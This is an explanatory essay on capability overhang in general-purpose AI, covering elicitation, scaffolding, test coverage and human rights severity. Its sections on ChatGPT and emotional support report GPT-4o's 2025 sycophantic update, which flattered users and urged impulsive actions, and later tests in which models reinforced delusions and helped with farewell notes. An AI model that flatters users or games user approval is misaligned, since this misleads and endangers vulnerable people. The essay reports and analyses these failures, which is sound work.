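# Capability overhang in general-purpose AI and why human rights harms are hard to foresee

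## What are a capability overhang and a human rights harm?

A capability overhang is the gap between what people could make a released artificial intelligence (AI) model do and what its developer and users know it can do. The term is used in discussing general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task and which companies can build into many different products. After a company tests and releases such a model, other people find abilities that the tests missed or add tools that create new ones. Many of these abilities are useful or harmless, but some lead to human rights harms, which damage something that human rights law protects, such as a person's privacy, health or physical safety. The person harmed may never have used the model.

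The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life. It describes the abilities of these systems as "jagged". At the end of 2025, leading systems answered doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists did but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Because their abilities are so uneven, a tester can infer rather little about how a system will do on one task from how it did on another.

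### From the model to the person in the photograph

In an invented example, a user uploads a photograph of a woman at a café table to a model that reads images. The model describes a green coat, a passing tram, and part of a sign with the café's name. The company that runs the service then connects the model to a web search, without retraining it. The user uploads the same photograph and asks where it was taken. The model reads the name off the sign, searches for it, compares the tram's colours with those of trams in three cities, and returns a street address. A further search on the address turns up the public page of a book club that meets there on Tuesday evenings.

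The *model* is the trained component that turns an input, here a picture and a question, into an output. The *AI system* is the model together with the instructions, tools, data access and interface through which people use it. Adding search changed the system but not the model. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its March 2023 system card (a developer's description of a release and its risks) for the model GPT-4. The card often analyzes the system as a whole, including the use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse that surround the model.

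Second Thoughts' 2026 newsletter essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* shows how much a model's surroundings can matter. On its own, a model answers questions and summarises documents, but it writes programs and prepares presentations when it runs inside a harness (also called *scaffolding*), which is software that splits a large job into pieces and calls the model for each. The boundary between a model and its surroundings is not always clear. OpenAI trained its model o3 to search the web and use tools in the middle of its reasoning, which AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* identifies as o3's key innovation. The search engine is still part of the surrounding system, but the model itself has learned to use it well.

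A *capability* is something a model can do under at least some conditions, such as reading small lettering in the blurred corner of an image. An *affordance* is something a setting permits and equips a model to do, such as searching the web or acting on someone's account. In the café example, the model could always read the lettering, but it could locate strangers only when it combined that capability with a new affordance.

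*Elicitation* is the effort to get the best performance a model can give on a task, through prompting, tools, scaffolding, extra computation or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). A tester who asks the photograph model what is in the picture gets a description, and may well conclude that the model does not locate people. A more persistent tester who asks for the street, has the model go over the sign letter by letter and lets it try ten times may get the address without a search engine. The first tester has *under-elicited* the model, which means getting less out of it than a capable user could and so underestimating it. Specialists under-elicit models too. OpenAI left the base version of GPT-4 (the version produced by initial training) out of the comparison in its system card because the outside experts it had asked to look for bad behaviour found that version hard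 to use well enough to bring the behaviour out.

A *post-training enhancement* is any technique that improves what a model can do after its initial training, including tools and scaffolding. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from such techniques and from extra computing power at the time of use, while earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more training data. A growing share of what a model can do therefore emerges after its initial training.

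Several parties stand between the laboratory and the woman at the café. The *developer* makes the model. A *downstream developer* builds a product on it, such as an app that identifies holiday spots from snapshots. A *deployer*, such as a travel agency or a private detective, uses the product on or for people. The user is the person who has the picture. The woman is a *rightsholder*, a person whose human rights the system may affect whether or not she uses it, and she hasn't agreed to any of this. Human rights specialists use similar chains. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, from the responsible business consultancy BSR, links each actor in the chain to possible effects on people. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the UN Human Rights Office's B-Tech project on technology companies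 includes suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, actors in the system's life cycle, and users or operators.

### What nobody knew about GPT-4

Just after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, described the model's overhang in issue 321 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2023). He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the companies deploying GPT-4 had any idea how far its abilities extended, so nobody knew the full extent of its plausible misuses or harms either. He attributed the overhang to a combination of improvements. GPT-4 did markedly better than its predecessors on hard tests, accepted images as well as text, and could take in much longer inputs. A developer can check an improvement in one skill by testing that skill, but a model that reads a picture, holds a long document alongside it and reasons better about both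 has far more combinations of abilities than anyone will try before launch. Clark thought the uses on show that month were "the comparatively dumb ones", and expected the rest to emerge over months and years through what he called collective discovery.

Taken literally, Clark's claim overstates how little OpenAI knew. OpenAI had engaged more than 50 experts to help it understand the model and the risks of deploying it, and had said that the new capabilities brought new "risk surfaces". Clark offered no measurement, and he was writing about a competitor's product. He could still claim that OpenAI knew only part of the model's range of capabilities and could not say how large the rest was, and this weaker claim is enough to support his conclusion about harms.

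The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written three years later by a much larger group, also agrees. It states that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the world, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". The report also finds that benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. An overhang is therefore a reason to suppose that a developer's list of a model's capabilities is incomplete, but it is no reason to suppose that every model has great hidden capabilities.

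In the same issue, Clark described how quickly outsiders can join in discovering what a model can do. Stanford researchers had taken LLaMa, a Facebook language model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) had leaked, and trained it further on answers generated by one of OpenAI's commercial models. The result, Alpaca, cost them about $600. In their own blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 pairings and the OpenAI model won 89. This is weak evidence about rare or difficult abilities, but it shows that people who had no part in a model's original testing can change it substantially and cheaply.

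Even a complete list of an AI system's capabilities would not be a list of the harms it could cause. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that a system's properties are only loosely linked to its transformative effects, because those effects depend so much on the environment in which people use it and are not yet settled at release. The UN Human Rights Office makes a similar point about rights in the UNRIC interview *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, saying that the implications of generative AI depend on the tool, the sector and the wider context, such as the state of the rule of law in a country. For example, a café's address is a convenience in most places, but it becomes evidence where the police want to know who met there.

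### OpenAI's other meaning

In January 2026 OpenAI began using the same phrase with a different meaning. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what the systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them at scale. Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, describes it in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) as the gap between those who are taking advantage of the tools and everybody else. In all three versions, the problem is that most people do too little with the tools, and the solution is for them to use the tools more.

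OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while working towards an answer, and labelled the total "thinking capabilities". Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, the user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The ratio per message was almost three, so much of the sevenfold difference comes from heavy users sending more messages. OpenAI's employees used on average 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user, and more than five times as many per message.

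OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the proxy is imperfect because it does not accurately measure the limit of what the tools can do. This limitation matters more than its place in a footnote suggests. The overhang is defined by comparing what the tools can do with how people use them, but OpenAI measures it by comparing users with one another. The figure would therefore still be seven even if the heaviest users were missing most of what the model could do. OpenAI also acknowledges in the methodology note that Plus subscribers may use ChatGPT more intensively than the average resident, especially in poorer countries, that the sample excludes the most expensive plan and the capabilities available only to programmers, and that reasoning tokens are one of several proxies for depth. OpenAI takes the exclusions to mean that the real gap is larger. That may be so, but tokens measure effort rather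 than tasks completed, and someone with easy questions doesn't need more of them.

The report's simpler figures are better evidence of a gap in use. Among monthly active users of the paid Enterprise version, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger outside the company, has the same impression and writes in *The Three AI Pills* that most people have no idea what the most advanced systems can do for them.

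### How the two gaps fit together

In Clark's sense, a model's capability overhang is everything people could make the model do that neither its developer nor any of its users know about. In OpenAI's sense, it is everything people could make the model do that typical users don't draw on. People generally don't use abilities that nobody knows about, so Clark's overhang is one part of the larger gap that OpenAI describes. However, OpenAI's figure of seven compares uses that people already make of the model, so it provides no information about the unknown abilities.

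OpenAI wants users to move "from asking questions to delegating work", which means handing over repeatable, multi-step jobs that use tools. This enlarges *U*, as intended. It also puts the model in more settings, with more data and more affordances, any of which may reveal something outside *K*. For example, a chat user might ask the photograph model about one picture, while a user who delegates might give it a folder of 4,000 and ask for a spreadsheet of where and when each was taken, with sources. If the woman from the café appears in eleven of those pictures, the task tracks her, even if nobody involved ever thought of it as tracking people.

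When people delegate work to ChatGPT, the results can affect others who never open the app. Fleurique Franke, whom OpenAI presents as an example user, is a Dutch general practitioner with two clinics and roughly 4,300 patients. She built her own versions of ChatGPT to draft replies to patients from national guidelines. She reviews and personalises the drafts, and estimates that they save her a third of her time. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone was harmed, but Franke is both downstream developer and deployer, and her patients' health depends on the drafts.

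People do learn from this sort of use, so *K* grows too, and Clark's collective discovery is how the overhang shrinks. But the same event can both reveal a capability and cause harm. OpenAI writes that the ways people found to apply ChatGPT shocked it, and that it does not yet know the full extent of how AI will fit into business or personal life. It also says that it designs its tools for uses it did not anticipate, and presents this as an advantage. Halting the development of new models would not close the gap either, if thezvi is right that a lot of "unhobbling", removing the obstacles to what existing models can do, would remain even then.

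### What counts as a human rights harm

The UN's formal term for a human rights harm is an "adverse human rights impact". *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a UN guide for companies, defines this as an action removing or reducing a person's ability to enjoy their human rights. These rights include, at a minimum, those in the International Bill of Human Rights and in the International Labour Organization's 1998 declaration on basic rights at work, which covers trade unions, forced labour, child labour and discrimination in employment. The International Bill consists of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the two 1966 treaties that turned it into international law, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. By 2012, more than 150 states had ratified each treaty.

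Without web search, the photograph model's description of a green coat hardly affects the woman's human rights. With web search, her right to privacy is at stake (Article 17 of the civil and political covenant). If the person searching is a violent former husband, so are her right to security of the person (Article 9) and possibly her right to life (Article 6). If she gives up the book club because she is afraid to go, she loses some of her right to take part in cultural life, which Article 15 of the economic, social and cultural covenant protects. Not every unwelcome exposure is a human rights harm, since Article 17 forbids only arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and a friend who recognises her in the picture does not interfere in either way. The covenants bind states and generally place no direct legal duty on companies, whose responsibilities the UN sets out in separate Guiding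 Principles. A company can therefore be involved in a harm to someone's rights without having broken a treaty.

Human rights harms are assessed for each person separately, whereas an engineer would naturally judge a product by its overall effect on users. Suppose the holiday app has a million users, of whom 999,999 find the beach they were looking for and one finds the woman. The average user is better off, and total welfare may be higher too. But the app has still helped to take away one person's privacy and perhaps her safety, and the other users' benefits don't offset that harm. The United Nations guide draws a contrast with carbon credits, explaining that human rights have no equivalent of an off-set, so a benefit in one area cannot cancel a failure in another. BSR includes opportunities as well as risks among the human rights impacts of generative AI, which is compatible with this rule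 as long as one is not subtracted from the other.

The rule requires those responsible to prevent the harm or reduce it as far as possible, and to put right what remains, rather than offset it against other people's gains. It does not require society to refuse every technology that harms anybody, so the cost-benefit objection that such a society would have no ambulances does not apply. An average would also hide who the one person is. The guide warns that the most severe harms may fall on people who are already vulnerable or marginalised. For example, a woman in hiding has much more to lose from a correct address than a tourist has.

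Rights are also counted one at a time. International law ranks none above another, and a single search result can reduce several at once. Listing them separately helps in remedying the harm. For example, taking down the book club's page partly restores the woman's privacy, but it doesn't make her safer if the man has already read it.

### Severity, and why likelihood stands apart

No company can deal with every possible harm at once, so the United Nations has companies start with the most severe. *Scale* is how grave the harm is, and *scope* is how many people it reaches. *Remediability* is how far anyone can restore those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before, and money counts only so far as it achieves that. A harm can be severe on any one of these grounds, so a grave enough harm is severe even if it reaches few people. Scope is the number of people harmed,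 without subtracting the people helped. According to the official commentary, which Shift's *Pillar 2* reproduces, some small and medium-sized companies can have severe impacts and must take corresponding measures whatever their size. For example, a two-person firm that adds web search to a photo app might have severe impacts.

Before the search tool is added, a typical mistake by the photograph model is getting the colour of a coat wrong, which is trivial and easy to correct. With the tool, the scale of the harm ranges from embarrassment to death, depending on who is asking. The scope may be one woman, or everyone in an online album if somebody runs the tool on all the photographs. Remediability is poor because nobody can make a man forget an address, and the only effective remedy may be for the woman to move house. Delay makes the harm harder to remedy, and the guide tells companies to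 deal early with harms that would become irreparable if they waited.

Likelihood is a separate matter. Conventional risk management multiplies the two,

expected harm = probability × severity,

so that a small enough probability shrinks any harm to nothing much. The United Nations guide acknowledges this practice and departs from it. Severity is the dominant factor. Probability can help to decide the order in which a company takes up potential harms, but a low probability alone does not justify giving a severe one less priority. A rate that looks negligible can in any case conceal a good many people. If one request in a million came from somebody hunting a person, a service with 50 million requests a month would assist 50 such hunts every month.

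General-purpose models give a further reason to assess the likelihood and severity of a harm separately. Estimating how often something will happen requires a record of past cases, or at least a list of the ways it could happen, and neither exists for an ability that nobody has noticed. Judging severity requires much less information. Anyone who has worked with women in hiding can say how bad it would be if a stranger could work out their address from a snapshot, without knowing whether one user in a thousand or one in ten million would try it.

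## Why can developers not list a general-purpose model's uses before release?

Some AI developers can list how people will use their product. For example, a bank that orders a credit-scoring system wants to predict whether loan applicants will repay. The system affects these applicants, and its errors lead the bank either to lend to someone who defaults or to turn away someone who would have repaid. With a few years of loan records, the developer can count errors before launch and compare the error rates for women and men. The records have gaps, since the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and a landlord may later use the scores to choose tenants. But the developer knows what the system is for and can decide what to test.

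The developer of a general-purpose model sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its replies. Thousands of businesses may build on it. Nobody can define an error for all of them, since an invented symptom is a serious mistake in a doctor's letter but acceptable in a novel. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a seeming paradox, that fairness depends on context but general-purpose AI has no particular context. One of its examples is speech recognition, which works less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A tester can count the wrong words without knowing where the software will be used, but the count can't reveal what harm they will do. If a court uses the software for transcripts, the errors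 enter the official record and may affect a judgment.

### Who knows what along the chain

In a hypothetical example, a six-person company builds a homework helper on a large developer's model, and a school district gives it to 9,000 pupils. A fourteen-year-old pupil asks the helper at midnight how to stop feeling hungry.

The developer knows how it trained the model, what it tested and which requests the model should refuse, but the homework helper did not exist when it released the model. BSR observes that uses are "likely undetermined" at this stage, which makes it hard to design safeguards for any one of them. The developer can monitor traffic later, but the pupil will already have received her answer.

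The six-person company intended the model to help with fractions and essays, wrote the instructions and filters around it, and has probably tested it on fractions. But the company knows little about what the model learned in training or how it responds to a child with an eating disorder, and it employs nobody who could judge the response.

The school district knows its pupils' ages and home languages, and its counsellors could name the ones they worry about. But it can't tell which safeguards belong to the model and which to the app, and it may assume that somebody further up the supply chain has tested for this. BSR finds that across the industry, the organisations closest to a use are often better placed to notice a risk to rights, but many are small and lack the money or technical skill to act on it.

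Only the pupil knows why she is asking. If she types in something a friend told her in confidence, the friend's rights are at stake too, though the friend does not know the homework helper exists.

Raman and colleagues want providers to disclose whom they supply, and deployers to share information about their users and evaluate the system where people actually use it. In the example, the developer would then have learned that children were using its model, which would have been useful. But nobody would have learned about the midnight question in advance, because the homework helper became a source of dieting advice only when the pupil asked.

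### How much can a test cover?

Suppose that a developer tries to list the uses anyway. It writes down 30 tasks, 20 groups of people whom the model might affect, 10 languages, 5 tool set-ups and 8 settings, such as a school or a hospital. Each list is short, but together they give

30 × 20 × 10 × 5 × 8 = 240,000 combinations.

One conversation shows little about any combination, and testing each with 100 conversations would take 24 million. For comparison, Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated just over 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants, or about 650 for each variant, to test how models respond to people in a mental health crisis. It published the results in August 2026 and calls the study the most expansive independent evaluation of its kind. Adding a sixth tool set-up to the developer's list would create 48,000 more combinations.

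The figure of 240,000 overstates the task, because a model behaves much the same across many similar combinations. A developer could instead test every *pair* of options, such as each task with each group and each language with each setting. The two longest lists form 600 pairs, so this takes at least 600 tests and perhaps not many more. Testing pairs finds a fault that depends on two conditions, but it can miss one that depends on three or more, such as a request about food from a child in a product for schools. It also covers only what is on the five lists, and although adding another list is easy, someone has to think of it first.

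Testers can avoid the lists by drawing conversations at random. Suppose they check 10,000 and find no harm in any. If the true rate of harm is *p* and the conversations are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The highest rate that the testers cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one at which that probability is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000.

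A clean test of 10,000 conversations is therefore compatible with a harm rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 harmful conversations in 100 million. That is an upper limit, and the real number may be zero, but lowering the limit to 30 would take ten million clean test conversations. *AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, illustrates the same asymmetry with lying. One lie in a hundred tests shows that a model can lie, but a hundred honest answers show only that it didn't lie in those cases. By the formula above, a model that lies about 3% of the time could still answer honestly in all hundred tests.

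This reasoning assumes that the test conversations are like a random sample of real use, and that the graders notice every harm. The first assumption usually fails. Before release there is no real use of the new model to sample, so developers take conversations from older models or write their own. People then do new things with the new model, partly because it is better. They may also talk to it for weeks, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the places where the company's safeguards need strengthening.

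Suppose testers leave out a use that accounts for one in 1,000 real conversations, and 5% of the conversations in that use cause harm. Over 100 million conversations, this use would produce 5,000 harmful ones. Testers would find none of them, whether they ran 10,000 test conversations or ten million, because their tests don't cover that use. A random sample of 10,000 real conversations would include about ten from this use, but there would still be about a 61% chance that none of those was harmful.

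A benchmark can include a use that barely affects the overall score. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) reports that 332 of the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, concern mental health. Of those 332, 26.8% are about postpartum depression (about 89 conversations), 4.5% are about suicidal crisis (about 15) and 0.9% are about psychosis (about 3). A model that handled all three psychosis conversations well could still, at 95% confidence, fail in as many as 63% of such conversations, and the overall score would not show it.

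Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in a remark quoted by CFG that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do.

### ChatGPT and emotional support

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the old version on 28 April and explained what had happened the same week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

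OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together had weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI therefore faced the problem of combinations in its own training, before any customer had added a tool.

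The update had passed through several stages of review. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. No launch test measured sycophancy, and a trial that measures whether people like a response is a poor way to detect a harm they enjoy. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

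In an account of its own mistake, published within days, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier, and that this use "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. OpenAI knew that the use existed, because it already had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process for deciding on a launch. The company had not caught up with how much the use had grown, or with how an update meant to please people might affect those who relied on the model most.

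The human rights at stake include the right to the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health, under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, and the right to life when a person is thinking of suicide. Children have further protection under the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes their best interests a primary consideration. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. Her mother had noticed her struggling in the autumn of 2024, months before the faulty update, so blaming that update alone would leave out part of the problem.

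In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how often such conversations occur, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| What the conversations may indicate | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

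The categories overlap, and the message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it detects them can change the numbers a lot. By September 2026, the company counted more than a billion weekly users. If the share had stayed at 0.15%, that would be more than 1.5 million people every week.

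OpenAI announced at the same time that it would add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports results on the new tests for the version of GPT-5 released in August, before the tests existed. That version had scored 0.874 and 0.805 out of 1 on the existing tests for self-harm, but on the new tests it scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health. The October version scored 0.976 for emotional reliance and 0.926 for mental health.

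The contrast suggests that the August model was weakest where OpenAI had no test, though the way OpenAI chose cases probably exaggerates the difference. It built the new tests around conversations that its models were handling badly, so low first scores were likely, and it says that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the later scores partly measure how well the model had learned the guides. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses. That improvement is substantial but smaller than the jump in the automated scores might suggest, though the automated scores used a different model for comparison. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

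### After the new tests

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2026 that people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from that model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The newspaper also linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. These links do not establish that the conversations caused the deaths.

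The newer models also do better in tests by outsiders. Transluce used 157 simulated users, many designed as difficult cases, to compare models from eight developers. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. However, Transluce could test the older models only through the API, and they may have behaved differently in the apps people used.

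Transluce graded 14 kinds of behaviour and identified half of them only during the evaluation, even though it had chosen a single use, worked with more than 30 clinical experts and received anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations. One that it identified during the evaluation was a willingness to help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves. Some models also still helped with farewell notes. The models aren't great at detecting such distress, Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios' *Study* (2026), "and they'll still help with the task".

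OpenAI observed in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) that most evaluations had focused on emergencies, leaving everyday conversations about stress or relationships poorly understood. Its new benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% are not acute, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. The mix of topics does not match how often they come up in ChatGPT, so benchmark scores don't measure how often harm occurs. OpenAI also wrote the test and used one of its own models to grade it.

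OpenAI now regularly tests its models for emotional reliance. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), emotional reliance is one of six categories in the tests for users under 18, and Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. Outside tests of the product that teenagers use were less reassuring. Common Sense Media, an American children's media organisation, tested ChatGPT for Teens, and Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reports that the chatbot missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. Testers also held conversations of up to an hour about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on new teen accounts, and the linked parents received no alert. The OpenAI Foundation is one of the funders of the institute that ran the tests, so the institute has no obvious reason to be harsh. A better model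 doesn't help a child much if the parental alert fails, and OpenAI's tests of the model alone would not detect that failure.

### What studies of real use leave out

Once a model is in use, a developer can count what people do with it. In September 2025, Chatterji and colleagues published OpenAI's first large analysis of ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot interfaces, reports that the analysis found 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work, and that this share had risen quickly. Undark (2025) reports that about 2% of the nearly 1.6 million messages OpenAI studied, or some 30,000, concerned relationships and personal reflection. In June 2025, Anthropic had found that about 3% of conversations with its model Claude were for therapy, counselling, companionship and similar purposes.

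These percentages count messages and conversations rather than people, so they can understate how many people seek emotional support. If someone sends 99 messages about recipes and one about wanting to die, only 1% of their messages count as personal. In OpenAI's October figures, signs of heightened attachment appeared in 0.03% of messages but among 0.15% of weekly users. Sorting by topic can also hide emotional uses, because a classifier may well file a request for help with a farewell letter under writing.

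The figures also cover only the companies' own chatbots, so they would not include the fourteen-year-old with the homework helper, who reached the model through another firm's product. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* attributes much of the general ignorance about chatbots and mental health to the companies' deliberate opacity. Transluce improved matters in 2026 by releasing, as part of its evaluation, a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. But that dataset is also based on conversations, which rarely record what the user did next.

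People who never use the model are the hardest to find in this kind of data. Suppose a man comes to believe, over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, that his sister is poisoning him. A developer that searches its logs for signs of psychosis may count him. His sister appears only in his messages, and if he attacks her, the log does not record the attack. She can't rate the chatbot's replies and may never learn about them. The same goes for a classmate in a fabricated image or an employee whose manager used a model to write a dismissal. To count these harms, researchers would have to start with the people harmed, in hospitals, courts and shelters, and trace the harm back to a model, whereas studies of chat logs start with the conversations.

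## How do tools, scaffolding and further training raise what a released model can do?

Even if a developer tested every current use of a model, the tests would cover only the model as it stood that day. Other people can improve it after release, as the makers of Alpaca did. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews such post-training enhancements and sorts them into five types: prompting, tools, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Some developers now offer a sixth type by letting customers set how much computation a model uses for each answer.

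### Six ways to improve a trained model

Suppose a housing adviser wants a model to check whether an eviction notice gives a tenant enough time. She can start with the *prompt*, the text that goes into the model. If she includes four old notices with the correct verdicts, the model can pick up the pattern without further training. This is called few-shot prompting. She can also tell the model to work through the dates before giving a verdict, a technique called chain of thought. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text so far. After writing down the delivery date and the length of the notice period, the model can use both in the next step instead of having to reach the verdict all at once.

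To use a *tool*, the model writes a request, such as a search query, in a format that outside software recognises. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The adviser could connect a database of housing law and a date calculator. Toolformer, a research model from 2023, learned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. A tool doesn't always help, even with the task it is meant for. The translator did not significantly improve Toolformer's translation.

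*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, defines a *scaffold*, or harness, as the part of a system that determines what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the job ends. In the adviser's harness, one call to the model might extract the dates from the notice, ordinary code would count the days, another call would draft a letter to the landlord, and a last call would compare the draft with the notice. More ambitious harnesses let the model plan for itself. AutoGPT, which became popular among programmers in spring 2023, has GPT-4 write a list of sub-tasks, put them in order, store them in memory and carry them out.

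The adviser can also ask for *many attempts* and choose one. The simplest method is a majority vote. If the notice is too short according to 50 attempts and long enough according to 20, she accepts that it is too short. Another method is to train a second model, called a verifier, to recognise good answers. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each maths problem in a set, then submitted the one that a verifier rated highest. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (another word for weights) beat a model with 175 billion that had received only ordinary fine-tuning.

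*Fine-tuning* does change the model's weights. Google researchers trained their PaLM model further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, keeping the mathematical symbols that ordinary data cleaning removes. On a hard maths benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version of the further-trained model beat the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The adviser might similarly fine-tune a model on a few thousand decided eviction cases, if the developer offers fine-tuning or has published the weights.

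Finally, she can pay for *more computation per answer*. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before it replies. It can try an approach, detect an error such as a miscounted public holiday, and go back to correct it.

People often combine these methods, and anyone who can send text to a model can try prompts and simple scaffolds. The improvements can benefit anyone, including a landlord, who could use the same scaffold to pick out the tenants he can evict fastest.

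### Why small improvements can have large effects

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and a reliable checker can recognise a success. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 92%. A tester who tries once and a user who tries 50 times could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what the model can do.

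The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so that one failure does not make another more likely. In practice, the same model makes every attempt and may fail each time for the same reason. Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, for an average of 5%. With fifty attempts at each task, it would solve only about 50% of the tasks.

The checker matters just as much. If it passes every correct answer but also one wrong answer in 20, and the user takes the first answer that passes, that answer is right only about 51% of the time. Programmers have good checkers because they can run the code. A version of AlphaCode, a programming model, with 300 million parameters did better with a million attempts per problem than one with 9 billion parameters did with a thousand. The housing adviser can check a date but not whether a letter will make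 a frightened tenant feel worse. People with harmful aims sometimes have good checkers too. For example, a man hunting for a woman's address can compare each suggestion with street photographs.

Long tasks have a different problem, because one mistake can ruin them. If a task has *n* steps and the model gets each right with probability *p*, then

probability of completing the task = *p*^*n*.

A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. Testing single steps would show an improvement of four percentage points, even though users would see the system go from failing most 20-step tasks to completing most of them.

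A scaffold can produce this kind of improvement. Suppose it checks every step, catches four out of five mistakes, and has the model retry those steps once. The success rate per step then rises from 95% to 98.8%, and the success rate over 20 steps from 36% to 79%.

This calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and that no later step can repair an earlier one. Real mistakes tend to cluster, because a model that misreads the notice at the start may go on misreading it. If the average error rate stays the same, clustering leaves more runs without mistakes than the formula predicts. But it also makes the second try less useful, since the model may well repeat the error. The formulas are therefore poor forecasts for any particular system, but they show how an ability that looked useless in a test can become usable without any great advance in the model.

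### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a maths exam is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the factor by which training computation would have to grow to improve performance as much as the enhancement does.

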